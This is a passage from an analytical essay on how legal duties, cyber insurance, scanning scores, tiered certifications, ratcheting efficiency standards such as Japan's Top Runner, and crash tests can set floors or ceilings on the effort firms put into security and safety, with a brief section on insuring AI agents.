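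Somebody also has to decide which measures are state of the art. In Germany, operators and their industry associations can propose security standards for their own sector, which BSI then approves. Schmitz warns that the associations have an interest in getting their members' existing practice approved, even if better measures are available. TeleTrusT, Germany's IT security association, grades individual measures with a published method and invites public comment on the results in its *State of the art*. Some of its members sell security products and may have the opposite incentive, to grade measures too generously. According to Clyde & Co's *Recalibrating IT security* (2025), the guidance isn't binding, but auditors, buyers and regulators often refer to it as an account of minimum measures. Firms can therefore end up treating guidance on the state of the art as another list to complete, and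 do nothing beyond it.

### Data protection, emissions and safety at work

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies a state-of-the-art standard less strictly. Its Article 32, *Security of processing*, requires organisations to choose security measures appropriate to the risk, "taking into account the state of the art" and "the costs of implementation". An organisation must be able to justify its choice, but it doesn't have to match the best practice available. Schmitz argues that the state of the art doesn't depend on an organisation's budget. A poor company can still argue that a particular measure costs too much for the risk involved. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also refers to the state of the art.

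A certificate helps under Article 32 but doesn't settle the matter. Advisera's *Security of processing* quotes the paragraph that lets an organisation use an approved code of conduct or certification as "an element" in showing that it complied. (An ISO 27001 certificate is not automatically an approved certification for this purpose.)

*VB v Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (2023), a case at the Court of Justice of the European Union, shows how the duty works after a breach. Hackers had taken data on millions of people from Bulgaria's tax agency, and one of them claimed compensation for the fear that someone would misuse it. The Court held that a breach alone doesn't prove that security was inadequate, but that the organisation must prove its measures were appropriate. *A Closer Look at the GDPR's Security Requirements* (2024) explains that judges must examine the substance of those measures.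 According to the law reporter ICLR, the judge first identifies the risks and then considers whether the measures suited them. Clifford Chance's *Court of Justice of the European Union on GDPR cybercrime* (2023) notes that an expert's report isn't always necessary or sufficient. An organisation with only a certificate to show would be in a weak position if a cheap and well-known measure would have stopped the attack.

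European law on industrial emissions is more specific than the GDPR about what best practice is. A factory's permit must reflect the "best available techniques" for its industry. In the definition Schmitz quotes, "best" means most effective at protecting the environment as a whole. A technique is "available" if firms in that industry could use it under economically viable conditions, considering its costs and advantages. Officials, companies and environmental groups exchange data on how well real plants perform, the European Commission publishes conclusions for each industry, and the local authority turns these into emission limits. A cement maker can therefore look up its limit, and it need not go beyond that limit until the next revision.

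The British duty to reduce risk "so far as is reasonably practicable" depends more directly on cost. It is the central duty in the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974, and is usually interpreted according to *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a miner killed by a rockfall. The Court of Appeal held that an employer must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble of reducing it, and may leave out a precaution only if that sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk. If a machine guard cost £15,000 and prevented injuries valued at £10,000, an ordinary cost-benefit test would reject it, but the British duty would probably require it. If the guard cost £500,000, the employer could lawfully leave it out.

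If an accident leads to a prosecution, the employer has to prove that it could not reasonably have done more. The Health and Safety Executive, the British regulator, reduces the uncertainty about how much is enough with approved codes of practice for particular hazards. It tells employers that following a code is enough on the points the code covers. An employer that departs from a code has to show that it met its legal duty in another way. On those points the code works much like a safe harbour, and could become a ceiling for the same reason.

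The duties differ in who decides, how much a firm can know beforehand, and whether cost is an excuse.

| Duty | Who decides what is enough | What a firm can know in advance | Do costs count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| German accepted rules | Most practitioners, often through published standards | Nearly everything | Only through what practitioners have been willing to adopt |
| GDPR Article 32 | The organisation, then a regulator or court | General guidance, but no final answer | Yes, weighed against the risk |
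| German nuclear licensing | The licensing authority, using current science | The terms of its licence | Not as an excuse for leaving out a necessary precaution |
| EU best available techniques | The Commission and national experts, then the permitting authority | The emission limits in its permit | Yes, for the industry as a whole |
| British reasonable practicability | The employer, then an inspector or court | Approved codes, where they exist | Yes, but only a grossly disproportionate cost is an excuse |

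### Do open duties leave firms guessing?

The main objection to an open duty is that a firm may not learn what the duty required until after an accident. The owner of the *Hooper* learned only in 1932 that it should have fitted a radio in 1928. Hindsight makes this worse, because a radio seems much more necessary after the barges have sunk. Courts can also disagree, and the majority in *Geier* worried that juries in different states might decide similar cases differently. Conflicting requirements are also a burden, as American state officials found when federal agencies required different security settings.

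The judges in *Kalkar* accepted that their approach left some uncertainty, but thought fixed rules would be worse. Such rules, they reasoned, would hold back both technical progress and protection, and parliament couldn't keep rewriting them as reactor science changed. Their argument is strongest where technology moves quickly and a mistake could be catastrophic, and weaker for a small shop that has no scientists to consult and needs to know whether to install an update this week.

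The threshold model suggests that uncertainty affects weak and strong firms differently. Here the bonus of 3 is the value of escaping liability. When the line is certain to be at 5, the weaker firm (v = 3) moves up to 5 and the stronger firm (v = 5) stays there. If a court is equally likely to put the line at 4, 5 or 6, the weaker firm drops to 4, where it earns 5 on average, because better odds of escaping liability aren't worth the cost of higher quality. The stronger firm rises to 6, where it earns 15 on average, compared with 14.5 if it stays at 5. With a smaller bonus or a wider range of possible lines, the stronger firm might stay at 5.

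An open duty also depends on courts being able to find out what the leaders do. Anyone could discover which tugs carried radios, but companies keep many of their security measures secret, so a judge may know only what appears in published standards. A leader may prefer this secrecy, because if its new precaution becomes the state of the art, it can't drop the precaution later without risking liability. Refrigerator makers may similarly hold back an innovation to avoid a stricter label. But a leader that plans to keep the precaution anyway gains when the law makes its rivals pay for one too.

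Lawmakers can reduce the guessing without making compliance a complete defence. They could give small firms a short list that counts as enough, as British codes of practice do for particular hazards, and require large firms to justify their choices, as Article 32 does. Texas partly does this by setting simpler requirements for its smallest businesses and giving no protection to those with 250 or more employees.

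## Why do cyber insurers look past certificates?

An insurer has to judge a firm's security before any breach, when it decides whether to sell a policy and how much to charge. If it misjudges, it pays for part of the damage. An auditor earns the same fee whether or not the client later suffers a breach, so an insurer has a stronger reason to care whether the client's controls work.

Insurance can also weaken a firm's reasons to do more than the minimum. Suppose a firm has a 4% chance each year of a breach that would cost it $1 million. Extra monitoring costs $15,000 a year and halves that chance, which saves $20,000 a year on average, so an uninsured firm should buy it. Now suppose the firm has a policy that pays everything above the first $100,000. The monitoring now saves the firm only $2,000 a year, while the insurer saves $18,000. The firm will buy it only if the insurer cuts the premium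 by at least $13,000 a year in return.

The insurer won't offer that discount unless it can tell that the monitoring exists and works. A certificate doesn't help much, because a firm that barely passed and a firm that far exceeded the standard hold the same one.

### Signed answers

Underwriters, who decide whether to insure an applicant, have traditionally relied on application forms. For *The Data that Drives Cyber Insurance*, Nurse, Axon and colleagues held a focus group with 12 insurance professionals in Britain, who described asking about a firm's turnover, staff numbers, industry and security, including whether it trained employees and how often it updated its software. With a large applicant, an underwriter might also meet the head of security. With a small one, the underwriter often had only the form, because there were too many applicants to examine closely and a competitor might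 ask fewer questions. But a claims specialist warned that "if you don't ask enough questions it comes back to bite you."

A badly worded form can mislead even when the applicant is honest. If it asks whether a firm runs penetration tests every quarter, a firm that runs them every month may have to answer no. The participants didn't think outside assessments would solve the problem either. They wanted to see penetration testers' reports, but wouldn't fully trust them because the insurer hadn't commissioned them. SOC 2 reports have the same drawback, and some may describe practices that the firm doesn't follow.

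An American lawsuit shows what can happen when an insurer relies on the applicant's word. Cottage Health, a hospital group, suffered a breach in 2013 that exposed thousands of patients' records, and paid $4.125 million to settle a claim by the patients. Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, describes how its insurer, Columbia Casualty, then sued to avoid paying. The policy excluded losses caused by a "failure to follow minimum required practices", including any failure to "continuously implement" the controls listed in the application. Columbia alleged that Cottage Health had falsely claimed to replace factory default settings and check regularly for software fixes. It argued that even a careless misstatement was enough to void the policy. Columbia's allegations don't establish that the answers were false.

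An exclusion like this turns a firm's own answers into its minimum standard. A hospital that usually installs software fixes within three days has a good reason to promise 30, since it could lose its cover if it breaks the promise. SOC 2 also tempts firms to promise less than they usually do. Meeting a standard "continuously" is also hard. In checks between audits, Verizon found that only about one in seven card-handling firms had every required control in place.

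The second case concerned multi-factor authentication (MFA), such as a password plus a phone code. Insurance Journal's *Travelers Wants Out of Contract With Insured That Allegedly Misrepresented MFA Use* (2022) reports that International Control Services (ICS), an electronics manufacturer in Illinois, told the insurer Travelers that it used MFA for administrator access. The chief executive and the person responsible for network security signed the application. The policy began in April 2022, and ransomware hit ICS in May. Travelers investigated and concluded that ICS had used MFA only to protect its firewall.

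Travelers asked a federal court to rescind the policy, or cancel it as if it had never existed. In August ICS agreed, and they jointly asked the court to declare the policy void "from its inception", according to Insurance Journal. ICS therefore had no cover for the attack, and no judge had to decide whether its statement was false.

Travelers avoided paying, but its question about MFA had not made ICS any safer. Travelers could have asked for proof before selling the policy, and had good reason to, because ICS had disclosed a December 2020 breach in which attackers used an administrator's password.

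The threat of losing cover should make applicants more careful, but it is hard to say how often insurers carry it out. In 2024, insurers closed 28,555 claims without payment and paid 9,941, according to the *Report on the Cybersecurity Insurance Market* from NAIC, the association of American state insurance regulators. Many of the unpaid claims weren't refusals, since over 10,000 were on excess policies, which pay only after another policy has run out. Pain and Romanosky (2026), in *Strengthening Cyber Resilience Through Insurance*, cite a global study in which 92% of the losses that clients reported fell within their cover (unrelated to the 92% figure for Cyber Essentials). Neither source counts policies that insurers voided over a false answer.

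### How to inspect a firm from outside

Insurers can check some answers with outside-in evidence, which is security data gathered by observing an organisation's systems from the internet. Scanning software starts with the firm's web address and looks for the firm's other websites, servers and internet addresses. The software may miss a subsidiary or include a server that belongs to someone else, so some vendors have staff correct the results by hand.

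The scanner then checks what it has found for services that anyone on the internet can reach, such as Remote Desktop Protocol (RDP), which lets a person control a Windows computer remotely and which ransomware gangs have often used to break in. It also checks whether servers run outdated software, whether their encryption works properly, and whether the firm's email settings make its messages hard to forge. Vendors also watch for infected machines that send spam or contact criminals' servers. Repeated scans can catch some of the lapses that an annual audit misses, and they show how quickly the firm fixes known flaws, which vendors call its patching cadence. In Gallagher Re's *Can scanning technologies predict claims?* (2023), a year of results predicted claims better than a single scan did.

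Next, the vendor combines the results into a score, and the insurer decides how to use it. Gallagher Re, a broker that arranges insurance for insurers, reported that 32 of 34 insurers had scanning data in 2023 and 23 of them used it in underwriting. Some refused applicants with exposed RDP, or limited what they would pay for certain losses. Few used scans directly to set prices, so a firm with an excellent score usually got no automatic discount.

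Insurers can keep scanning clients after selling them a policy. When a serious new flaw appears, they can look for clients who have it and warn them. Even in the most effective schemes, fewer than a quarter of clients actively responded to the warnings.

Bitsight, a competitor of SecurityScorecard, is one of the largest sellers of this data. It says in *Make better cybersecurity decisions with trusted data analytics* that its customers include insurers that together write more than half of the world's cyber insurance by premium. Araullo reports in *Cyber risk tools provide key insights, but limitations remain* that another broker, Lockton Re, tested tools from Cyberwrite, ISS, Kynd and Orpheus and concluded that insurers should use scans alongside other methods.

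### What predicts a claim?

Gallagher Re's *Scanning the Horizon* (2024) compared Bitsight's scanning data on about 62,000 companies in 67 countries with more than 1,000 sizeable insurance claims. A machine-learning model ranked the companies by their chance of making a claim. With the scanning data alone, the worst-ranked fifth were 3.17 times as likely to claim as the best-ranked fifth. Adding each company's revenue, industry, location and policy limit raised the ratio to 6.93.

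The higher figure therefore doesn't measure what scanning can do or how much good security helps. A large company in a heavily targeted industry would rank badly even if it were well defended. Revenue was the best single predictor, followed by the number of internet addresses a company had. Claims were also so rare that even if all of them had come from the worst-ranked fifth, about nine in ten companies in that group would have made none.

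The most important result for compliance ceilings is that the model was poor at distinguishing among the strongest 80% of companies. Those with the best visible security didn't make materially fewer claims than those with good security. Extra visible security may prevent few additional claims, or the best companies may differ mainly in ways a scanner can't detect. Either way, an insurer that relies on scans can justify rejecting the weakest applicants or charging them more, but can't justify the $13,000 discount that the firm in the earlier example needs. Scans therefore support a minimum standard but give the strongest companies little reason to exceed it.

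*Scanning the Horizon* estimates that insurers could have cut their loss ratio, the share of premiums they pay out in claims, by about 16% if they had dropped the worst-ranked fifth. Gallagher Re sells tools based on this kind of analysis, so it benefits from a favourable result. But it lists the weaknesses of its data and warns readers not to mistake correlation for cause.

Marsh McLennan's *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments* (2023) tested questionnaire answers instead. The company, which owns a large insurance broker, matched clients' answers with claims and reported incidents from November 2020 to November 2021. For each control, it divided the incident rate among firms without the control by the rate among firms with it. A ratio above 1 means firms with the control had incidents less often.

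| Control | Firms that had it | Incident rate without it ÷ rate with it |
|---|---|---|
| Software that enforces secure settings | 96% | 5.58 |
| Tools that manage administrator rights on staff computers | 35% | 2.92 |
| Aim to fix high-severity flaws within 7 days | 24% | 2.19 |
| Aim to fix critical flaws within 7 days | 53% | 1.57 |
| MFA for all remote logins | Not given | 1.25 |
| MFA for all administrator accounts | Not given | 0.85 |

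The first result is less solid than it looks, partly because only 4% of firms lacked the software. If the overall incident rate of 9.6% applies to the firms that answered this question, about 45% of those without the software had an incident, compared with 8% of those with it. Marsh McLennan doesn't give its sample size, but in a sample of 1,000, the 45% would represent about 18 of 40 firms. Marsh McLennan also considered each control separately, and firms without the software probably lacked other protections too.

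The two rows on fixing flaws suggest that some answers mainly reflect how well run a firm is. Critical flaws are more dangerous than high-severity ones, yet a promise to fix high-severity flaws within a week was the better predictor, and only a well-organised team is likely to make that promise.

Travelers rescinded ICS's policy over MFA for administrators, but firms that claimed to have this control had slightly more incidents than firms that didn't. MFA may still be useful, since large firms may be more likely both to adopt it and to attract attackers, and some firms may have given wrong answers, as ICS allegedly did. Firms that answered yes to all three of the study's questions about MFA did better, with a ratio of 1.44. An insurer that asks only whether a firm "has MFA" may therefore learn very little.

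Marsh McLennan also compared Bitsight's scans of 365,000 organisations with incidents from 2018 to 2021. It found 14 measures with a statistically significant link to incidents, and patching cadence had the strongest. Bitsight's summary doesn't give the size of the effects, and in such a large sample even a small effect can be statistically significant.

*Entity-Specific Cyber Risk Assessment using InsurTech Empowered Risk Factors* (2025) argues that questionnaire data may be too imprecise for underwriting and tests information from outside the firm. Some measures of a firm's customer reviews were significant predictors of its cyber risk. Poor reviews may reflect poor management, but they are unlikely to be why hackers choose a target. An insurer can use such a predictor to set prices even though it doesn't help the firm decide what to fix.

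### What a scan misses

A scanner can't detect most of what happens inside a network. Travelers couldn't have used one to find out whether ICS protected its internal servers with MFA, and a scan wouldn't have revealed that nothing inside Target's network separated one till from another. A scanner also can't check whether a firm's backups work, or whether an accountant would phone a supplier before paying into a new bank account.

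Scores can also vary by vendor. Gallagher Re compared how five vendors ranked the same companies and often found large differences. If one vendor gives a client a poor score, a broker could take the client to an insurer that uses a different vendor, much as a weak company can look for a lenient auditor.

When a score affects insurance, companies can end up trying to raise the score without improving their security. Bitsight advises companies to work on the measures most closely linked to incidents and to use their results to negotiate cover. It also tells them to look for the underlying weakness, which is better advice. Gallagher Re found, for example, that companies were more likely to claim if a scanner could see a particular email filter they used, perhaps because they had set it up badly. A company could hide the filter from scanners without fixing the set-up, and the model would rate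 the company as safer.

Multitask theory predicts displacement here too. A security team with a limited budget might fix problems on its websites, which a scanner checks every day, and put off a test of its backups. No published study seems to have measured how often this happens. Scores that cover a full year make a cleanup just before renewal less effective, but they don't make internal work more visible.

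### Lower prices and harder questions

Insurers have less power to demand good security when they are competing for customers. *Cyber rates are falling but insurers are asking harder questions* (Rosanes, 2026) cites an estimate that international cyber insurance rates fell by 43% from late 2023. Such a fall would cut a $50,000 premium to $28,500, so a firm that earned a 20% discount would save $5,700 instead of $10,000.

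*Cyber Insurance Losses Rise As Prices Keep Falling, NAIC Report Shows* (Hinton, 2026) reports that US cyber insurers' loss ratio rose from 48.7% in 2024 to 53% in 2025 while prices kept falling. Insurers may respond by raising prices or by choosing clients more carefully. Rosanes reports that they increasingly want evidence that a firm's controls are improving, instead of a completed checklist. The article is partly about a new product from the broker Aon that supplies such evidence, and Rosanes doesn't say how many insurers have changed their requirements.

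Faster attacks give insurers another reason to want current evidence. Hinton cites an estimate from the security company CrowdStrike that in 2018 attackers needed an average of 2.3 years to exploit a flaw, and now need about 10 hours. At that speed, attackers can exploit a flaw well before the next annual form is due, or before the end of the 14 days that the Cyber Essentials certificate allows for software fixes.

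Insurers have only partly changed their practice. IOA, an American broker, still warns clients that a wrong answer on an application can lead an insurer to deny a claim or rescind a policy. Pain and Romanosky think insurers still struggle to tell safer clients from riskier ones, so their terms don't always give weak firms a strong incentive to improve. They want insurers to collect more data automatically, including from clients' own networks. That data could reveal some of what scans miss, but a client that remembers the Cottage Health case may hesitate to give its insurer a daily record of its lapses.

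There is better evidence that insurers raise weak firms to a minimum standard. Pain and Romanosky cite a survey by the security company Sophos in which 76% of companies had invested more in security in order to apply for insurance. The survey, described in Sophos' *Recovery Costs from Cyberattacks Outpace Insurance Coverage* (2024), covered 5,000 technology and security managers in 14 countries. The answers are self-reported, and Sophos sells the kind of products these companies would have bought. Insurers also can't raise standards at firms without insurance, and Hinton cites an estimate that only 10% to 20% of small and medium-sized businesses buy cyber cover.

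Insurers still give certificates some weight. Small British firms can get free cover with Cyber Essentials, and an underwriter may look favourably on an ISO 27001 certificate. But there is little public evidence on whether ISO 27001 or SOC 2 still earns a discount, or how large it is. Certificates don't appear among the leading predictors that Gallagher Re and Marsh McLennan published. An insurer could use its own records to compare claims at certified and uncertified clients of the same size, in the same industry and with similar scan scores. If the certified firms claimed less often, the insurer could use certificates to identify differences in risk that the scans had missed.

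### Insuring AI

Insurers have much less evidence about risks from AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. An agent might delete a customer's database or make an unauthorised payment, and it may be unclear whether a cyber policy, a general liability policy or neither would cover the loss. *What the Gemini and Claude hacking incidents mean for cyber insurers* (Recamara, 2026) cites an industry report which found that most of insurers' exposure to AI agents is in policies not designed for autonomous systems.

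Some insurers exclude AI from ordinary policies and sell cover for it separately. Cowbell launched a standalone AI agent liability policy for smaller businesses in November 2026, according to Rosanes (2026), in *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs*. At the time, AI exclusions from the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording in the United States, were spreading. Other insurers are adding AI to existing policies. CFC, for example, wrote explicit AI cover into its intellectual property policy, according to Recamara (2026), in *CFC adds affirmative AI cover to its IP policy*.

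Under an exclusion, the firm bears the whole loss, which can give it more reason to be careful. In the earlier example, monitoring would again save the firm $20,000 a year instead of $2,000. But a small firm that would go bankrupt long before paying for all the damage has little reason to prevent the part it could not pay for.

The start-up AIUC is trying to combine certification with insurance. Its standard, AIUC-1, covers the security and reliability of AI agents. In *AIUC $40m*, the consultant Neely (2026) reports that the company has raised $40 million and that insurance underwriting backs the standard. Neely argues that "the premium becomes the audit", because an underwriter must price failures such as data leaks.

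Combining certification with insurance could improve on an ordinary certificate if whoever approves the agent loses money when the approval is wrong. If another company pays the claims, the certifier has about as much at stake as any other auditor. The price of insurance also has to vary with the agent's safety. If every certified agent gets the same terms, a developer gains nothing from the insurer by exceeding the standard.

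Policy limits weaken the incentive further. Neely mentions the idea that a $20 coding agent could cause $200 million of damage. An insurer whose policy pays at most $10 million has no financial reason to care about the other $190 million. Underwriters also learn from past claims, and so far few of these involve AI agents. Claims may eventually show which agents leak customers' data, but not which precautions would prevent a catastrophe that hasn't happened yet.

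## Can tiers and scheduled tightening keep a standard rising?

Insurers give firms little reason to exceed a standard, but the people who write it can try to keep firms improving. They can raise the required level, add higher levels for firms to aim at, or change what assessors test. A ratchet is a rule that raises a standard over time, often based on what the best performers already do.

### Copying the best performers

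Japan introduced efficiency standards for appliances around 1980, but they achieved little because officials seldom revised them and mostly negotiated them with manufacturers, according to *Assessment of the Japanese Energy Efficiency Standards Program*. The Top Runner programme took over in 1999. *Top Runner Program* (2015), a brochure from Japan's economy ministry (METI), describes its method. Officials find the most efficient product on sale in each category, allow for the technical progress they expect, and set a target for a future year. By that year, each manufacturer's products in the category must meet the target on average, weighted by the number shipped. A manufacturer can still sell an inefficient model if it sells enough efficient ones.

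The United States uses a similar idea for toxic air pollution. In the two decades before 1990, the EPA had wide discretion over these limits and set them for only seven substances (Wichers, Cooke and colleagues, *Regulation of Hazardous Air Pollutants Under the New Clean Air Act*, 1992). Congress then tied the limits to what factories were already achieving. For existing sources, such as cement kilns, the limit must be at least as strict as the average achieved by the best-performing 12% of similar sources, or by the best five if the category has fewer than 30 sources (EPA, 2015). A new source must at least match the best similar one. The agency must also consider whether stricter limits are achievable, as the D.C. Circuit (2013), a federal appeals court, explained.

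Suppose five firms each sell one refrigerator, and the models use 300, 350, 400, 450 and 500 kWh of electricity a year. A traditional minimum standard might ban anything above 450, so only the worst firm would have to improve. Top Runner would start from 300, so the other four firms would have to catch up. If officials expect technology to improve by 5%, the target becomes 285 and even the leader has to improve.

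If the same numbers were emissions from five factories, the American rule would average all five because there are so few. That would give a limit of 400, and the two dirtiest factories would have to clean up. Once they reached 400, recalculating the average would give 370, so the limit could tighten even if the best factory did nothing. But it could not fall below 300 until that factory improved. A Top Runner target with no allowance for progress would also stay at 300. Both rules are better at spreading good practice than at getting the best performer to improve.

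The calculation also leaves room for leniency. In *Cement Kiln Recycling Coalition v. Envtl. Protection Agency* (2001), the D.C. Circuit rejected a method in which the EPA identified the technology that the median top performer used, then based the limit on the worst results any source got with it. The EPA also loosened its proposed limits for boilers to allow for normal variation in emissions. NACAA (2012), an association of American air pollution agencies, found that in most categories this left the limit based on the single best boiler less strict than the limit based on the average of the best 12%.

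### What Top Runner achieved

Most products improved more than officials had forecast. In the first round, televisions improved by 25.7% against a forecast of 16.4%, and refrigerators by 55.2% against 30.5%, according to ECCJ's *Top Runner Program Outcomes* (2006). METI states in its brochure that every category beat expectations, but the brochure's table includes two that fell short. One was air conditioners, which improved by 16.3% against an expected 22.4%, according to slides published by APEC, the Asia-Pacific economic forum. Beating a forecast is weak evidence that the programme worked, because the forecast may have been too low and the products might have improved without the programme.

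Televisions later outpaced their target. Officials settled the 2012 targets around February 2009. *Ratcheting, Competition, and the Diffusion of Technological Change* (Amano and Ohashi, 2018) reports that the average model launched in 2011 scored 140 on a scale where 100 meets the target. Manufacturers didn't treat this target as a ceiling, but it also did little to push them. METI's *TV Sets* nevertheless lists the 2012 targets as remaining in force until fiscal 2025. Similarly, The Nation's *Japan to revise energy-saving targets for air conditioners* (2021) reported in October 2021 that the ministry was about to revise those targets for the first time in 15 years. Basing a new target on the best product makes it quicker to agree on, but doesn't ensure that anyone will set one.

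### Why leaders may hold back

Raising a standard to match the best performer gives that performer a reason to do worse. *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (Weitzman, 1980) examines this incentive in economic planning, where an enterprise that does well this year can expect a harder target next year. The enterprise has to weigh this year's reward against that harder target. Economists call the resulting loss of effort the ratchet effect.

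Suppose the leading refrigerator maker could launch a 270 kWh model a year before officials set the target. The early launch would earn it an extra $10 million, but the stricter target would later cost it $20 million, so it does better to wait. If there is a 60% chance that a rival will launch a 270 kWh model anyway, waiting has only a 40% chance of keeping the target at 300 kWh. The expected saving from waiting then falls to $8 million, which is less than the $10 million from launching early, so the leader launches.

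Competition can remove the ratchet effect when a firm expects a rival to set the target regardless, or when the leader wants a strict target because its rivals would struggle to meet it. Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2011), in *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, found substantial ratchet effects in a laboratory experiment on employment, which nearly disappeared when the researchers introduced competition into the labour market. But a worker whose employer keeps demanding more can look for another job, while a manufacturer can't escape a national standard without leaving the country's market.

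In Michaelis and Ziesemer's (2015) model of a rule like Top Runner, two manufacturers both offered less efficient products before the regulator set the target, even though they were competing. Efficiency then rose, but total energy use across the periods before and after was the same as without the rule. Total welfare still increased, partly because the manufacturers competed harder on price.

Japanese televisions seem to have followed this pattern in part. Amano and Ohashi studied 854 models from the six manufacturers that sold nearly all the country's sets. The efficiency of the best new models jumped around February 2009, just as officials settled the target, which suggests that manufacturers had been holding efficient models back. The jump appeared only among full high-definition sets. Their panels were newer, and making them efficient cost manufacturers similar amounts. For the older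 technology, the profit from launching an efficient set immediately seems to have outweighed the cost of a stricter target.

Amano and Ohashi then used an economic model to look for any manufacturer that would have gained from a stricter target, and found none. For one group of larger sets without full high definition, raising the target by a tenth would have cost the most efficient manufacturers about $19 million a year on average. Even a leading manufacturer exempt from the stricter target would have lost a little, because its rivals would have had to offer efficient sets and would have taken some of its customers.

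The same simulations show how a rising minimum can hurt leaders. Among sets without full high definition, the average efficiency of two manufacturers' sales fell by 6.7 and 2.2 percentage points under the standard. Both already made efficient sets, and some of their customers switched to rivals that the standard had forced to improve. The two kept making their best models rather than dropping to the minimum, but they had less to gain from developing better ones.

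These results depend on the model's assumption that manufacturers expect their rivals' current products to stay the same until officials set the target. *The Ratchet Effect* (Matejka, Mahlendorf and Schäffer, 2020) also shows that methods common in earlier research on managers' targets can detect a ratchet effect that doesn't exist. But if Japanese manufacturers did hold models back, some of the improvement after February 2009 came from delayed launches, and Top Runner would look more effective than it was.

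Basing a limit on the average of several leaders weakens each one's incentive to hold back. In a category of 100 factories, the American limit depends on the average of the best 12, so if one of them cuts its emissions by 12 tonnes, the limit falls by only one. But an industry can still hold back together. Amano and Ohashi recall that the US Justice Department accused carmakers of conspiring to restrain competition in pollution controls, and the case ended in a settlement. Carmakers also insisted in the 1970s that they couldn't meet new emission standards, but two months after the EPA extended the deadline, a major manufacturer announced that it could meet them.

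### Several levels instead of one

A higher tier gives firms that already meet the minimum another target. The US Defense Department's scheme for its contractors, the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), has three levels. Level 1 has 15 basic requirements, level 2 has 110, and level 3 adds 24 more to protect especially sensitive information. The contract determines which level a firm needs, so a firm at level 2 gains little from reaching level 3 unless it wants more sensitive work.

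Cyber Essentials Plus is a higher tier that adds independent testing but no new controls. It therefore rewards firms for proving that they meet the minimum, but not for exceeding it.

In the threshold model, a firm gets a bonus of 3 for reaching a quality of 5. Suppose a higher tier adds a more prestigious badge that requires a quality of 7 and brings a bonus of 6 instead of 3. The table gives the quality each firm would choose.

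| Firm | Badge at 5 only | Badge at 7 only | Both badges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak, v = 3 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Middling, v = 4 | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| Strong, v = 6 | 6 | 7 | 7 |

If only the lower badge exists, adding the higher one raises the strong firm from 6 to 7 and changes nothing for the others. If only the higher badge exists, adding the lower one raises the weak firm from 3 to 5 but drops the middling firm from 7 to 5, because it no longer has to reach 7 to earn a badge.

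LEED, an American certification for green buildings, has four levels: Certified, Silver, Gold and Platinum. Builders reach them by earning points for measures such as saving water or cutting energy use. Matisoff, Noonan and Mazzolini (2014), in *Performance or Marketing Benefits?*, examined 5,238 new buildings certified under versions of the scheme with 69 possible points. Gold required 39 points, and 523 buildings scored exactly that, while only 48 scored 38. Silver required 33 points, which 494 buildings scored, while 66 scored 32. These counts understate the clustering around the cut-offs, because LEED's reviewers often reject some claimed points at first, so cautious builders aim for a few more than they need.

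Matisoff and colleagues estimate that nearly 19% of the buildings scored higher than they would have without the cut-offs. They removed the scores nearest each cut-off, fitted a smooth curve to the rest and compared it with the actual counts. But the curve dips at the cut-offs when it should pass through them smoothly. It predicts 147 buildings at the 39-point cut-off and 383 at 42 points, probably because the data around 39 had been removed. Without the dips, the gap between the actual and predicted counts would be smaller, so 19% is probably too high.

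The clustering also doesn't show what these buildings would have scored without the tiers. Some builders surely added a point or two to reach Gold. Others may have stopped at 39 points because Platinum was 13 points away, when they would have earned 42 or 43 if the scheme had published only a score. The same uncertainty applies to ENERGY STAR refrigerators, which also cluster at their threshold. Some builders do continue to Platinum, and non-profit organisations were about twice as likely as for-profit firms to reach it.

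More tiers may still be better than fewer. Rysman, Simcoe and Wang, in *Differentiation Strategies in the Adoption of Environmental Standards*, found that builders of commercial property tend to choose a level that fewer nearby buildings hold, whether higher or lower. In a simulation with two levels instead of four, some builders did more to reach the upper level, but total investment fell. With only two levels, the best cut-off was between Silver and Gold. A cut-off at Platinum was too demanding to affect many buildings, and one at Silver let builders who would have aimed for Gold do less.

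A building that has only just reached its certification level can easily be undeserving of it. Gabe's *Market Implications of Operational Performance Variability* reports that about a third of LEED buildings probably misrepresent their performance to the market, because their actual energy use differs from the predictions that earned them points. Many of these buildings would drop a level if they lost a single point.

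### Crash tests and the untested side

Adding a new test can restart progress when nearly every product passes the old one. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, had long crashed cars into a barrier covering 40% of their width on the driver's side. Most models had earned the top rating, "good", in that test for over a decade. In 2012 IIHS added a small-overlap test, with a barrier that covers only 25% of the car's width and misses most of the structure built to absorb a crash. Most models initially got one of the two lowest ratings, "marginal" or "poor", according to Cars.com's *10 Cars Pass IIHS' New Passenger-Side Crash Test*.

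Manufacturers responded quickly. By June 2016, 13 of them had changed the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three-quarters of those vehicles then earned a good rating, according to IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016). But IIHS had tested only the driver's side. Mueller and Nolan (2016), in *Comparison of vehicle structure and occupant responses*, repeated the test on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that had good ratings on the driver's side. One performed at a good level, three were acceptable, two were marginal and one was poor.

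The Toyota RAV4 did worst. The barrier pushed up to 13 inches further into the passenger's side than into the driver's side, and a door came open. In the Nissan Rogue the difference was 10 inches, and the pillar holding the door hinges tore off. Only these two models looked different on each side under their covers. The Subaru Forester and Mazda CX-5 looked symmetrical but also did much worse on the passenger's side, probably because their makers had used stronger or thicker material on the driver's side.

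IIHS had encouraged manufacturers to start with the driver's side if that let them improve more vehicles quickly, since drivers often travel alone. The result shows how closely manufacturers followed the test, but it isn't clear evidence of a compliance ceiling. Without the test, manufacturers might have strengthened neither side, and the study didn't show that passengers were worse protected than before 2012.

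IIHS also ran the older 40% test on the passenger's side of two of the SUVs, including the RAV4, and both did well, which supports this explanation. Countries that drive on the left run that test on the other side of the car, so a manufacturer selling worldwide had a reason to protect both sides in that test, but no other organisation ran the small-overlap test.

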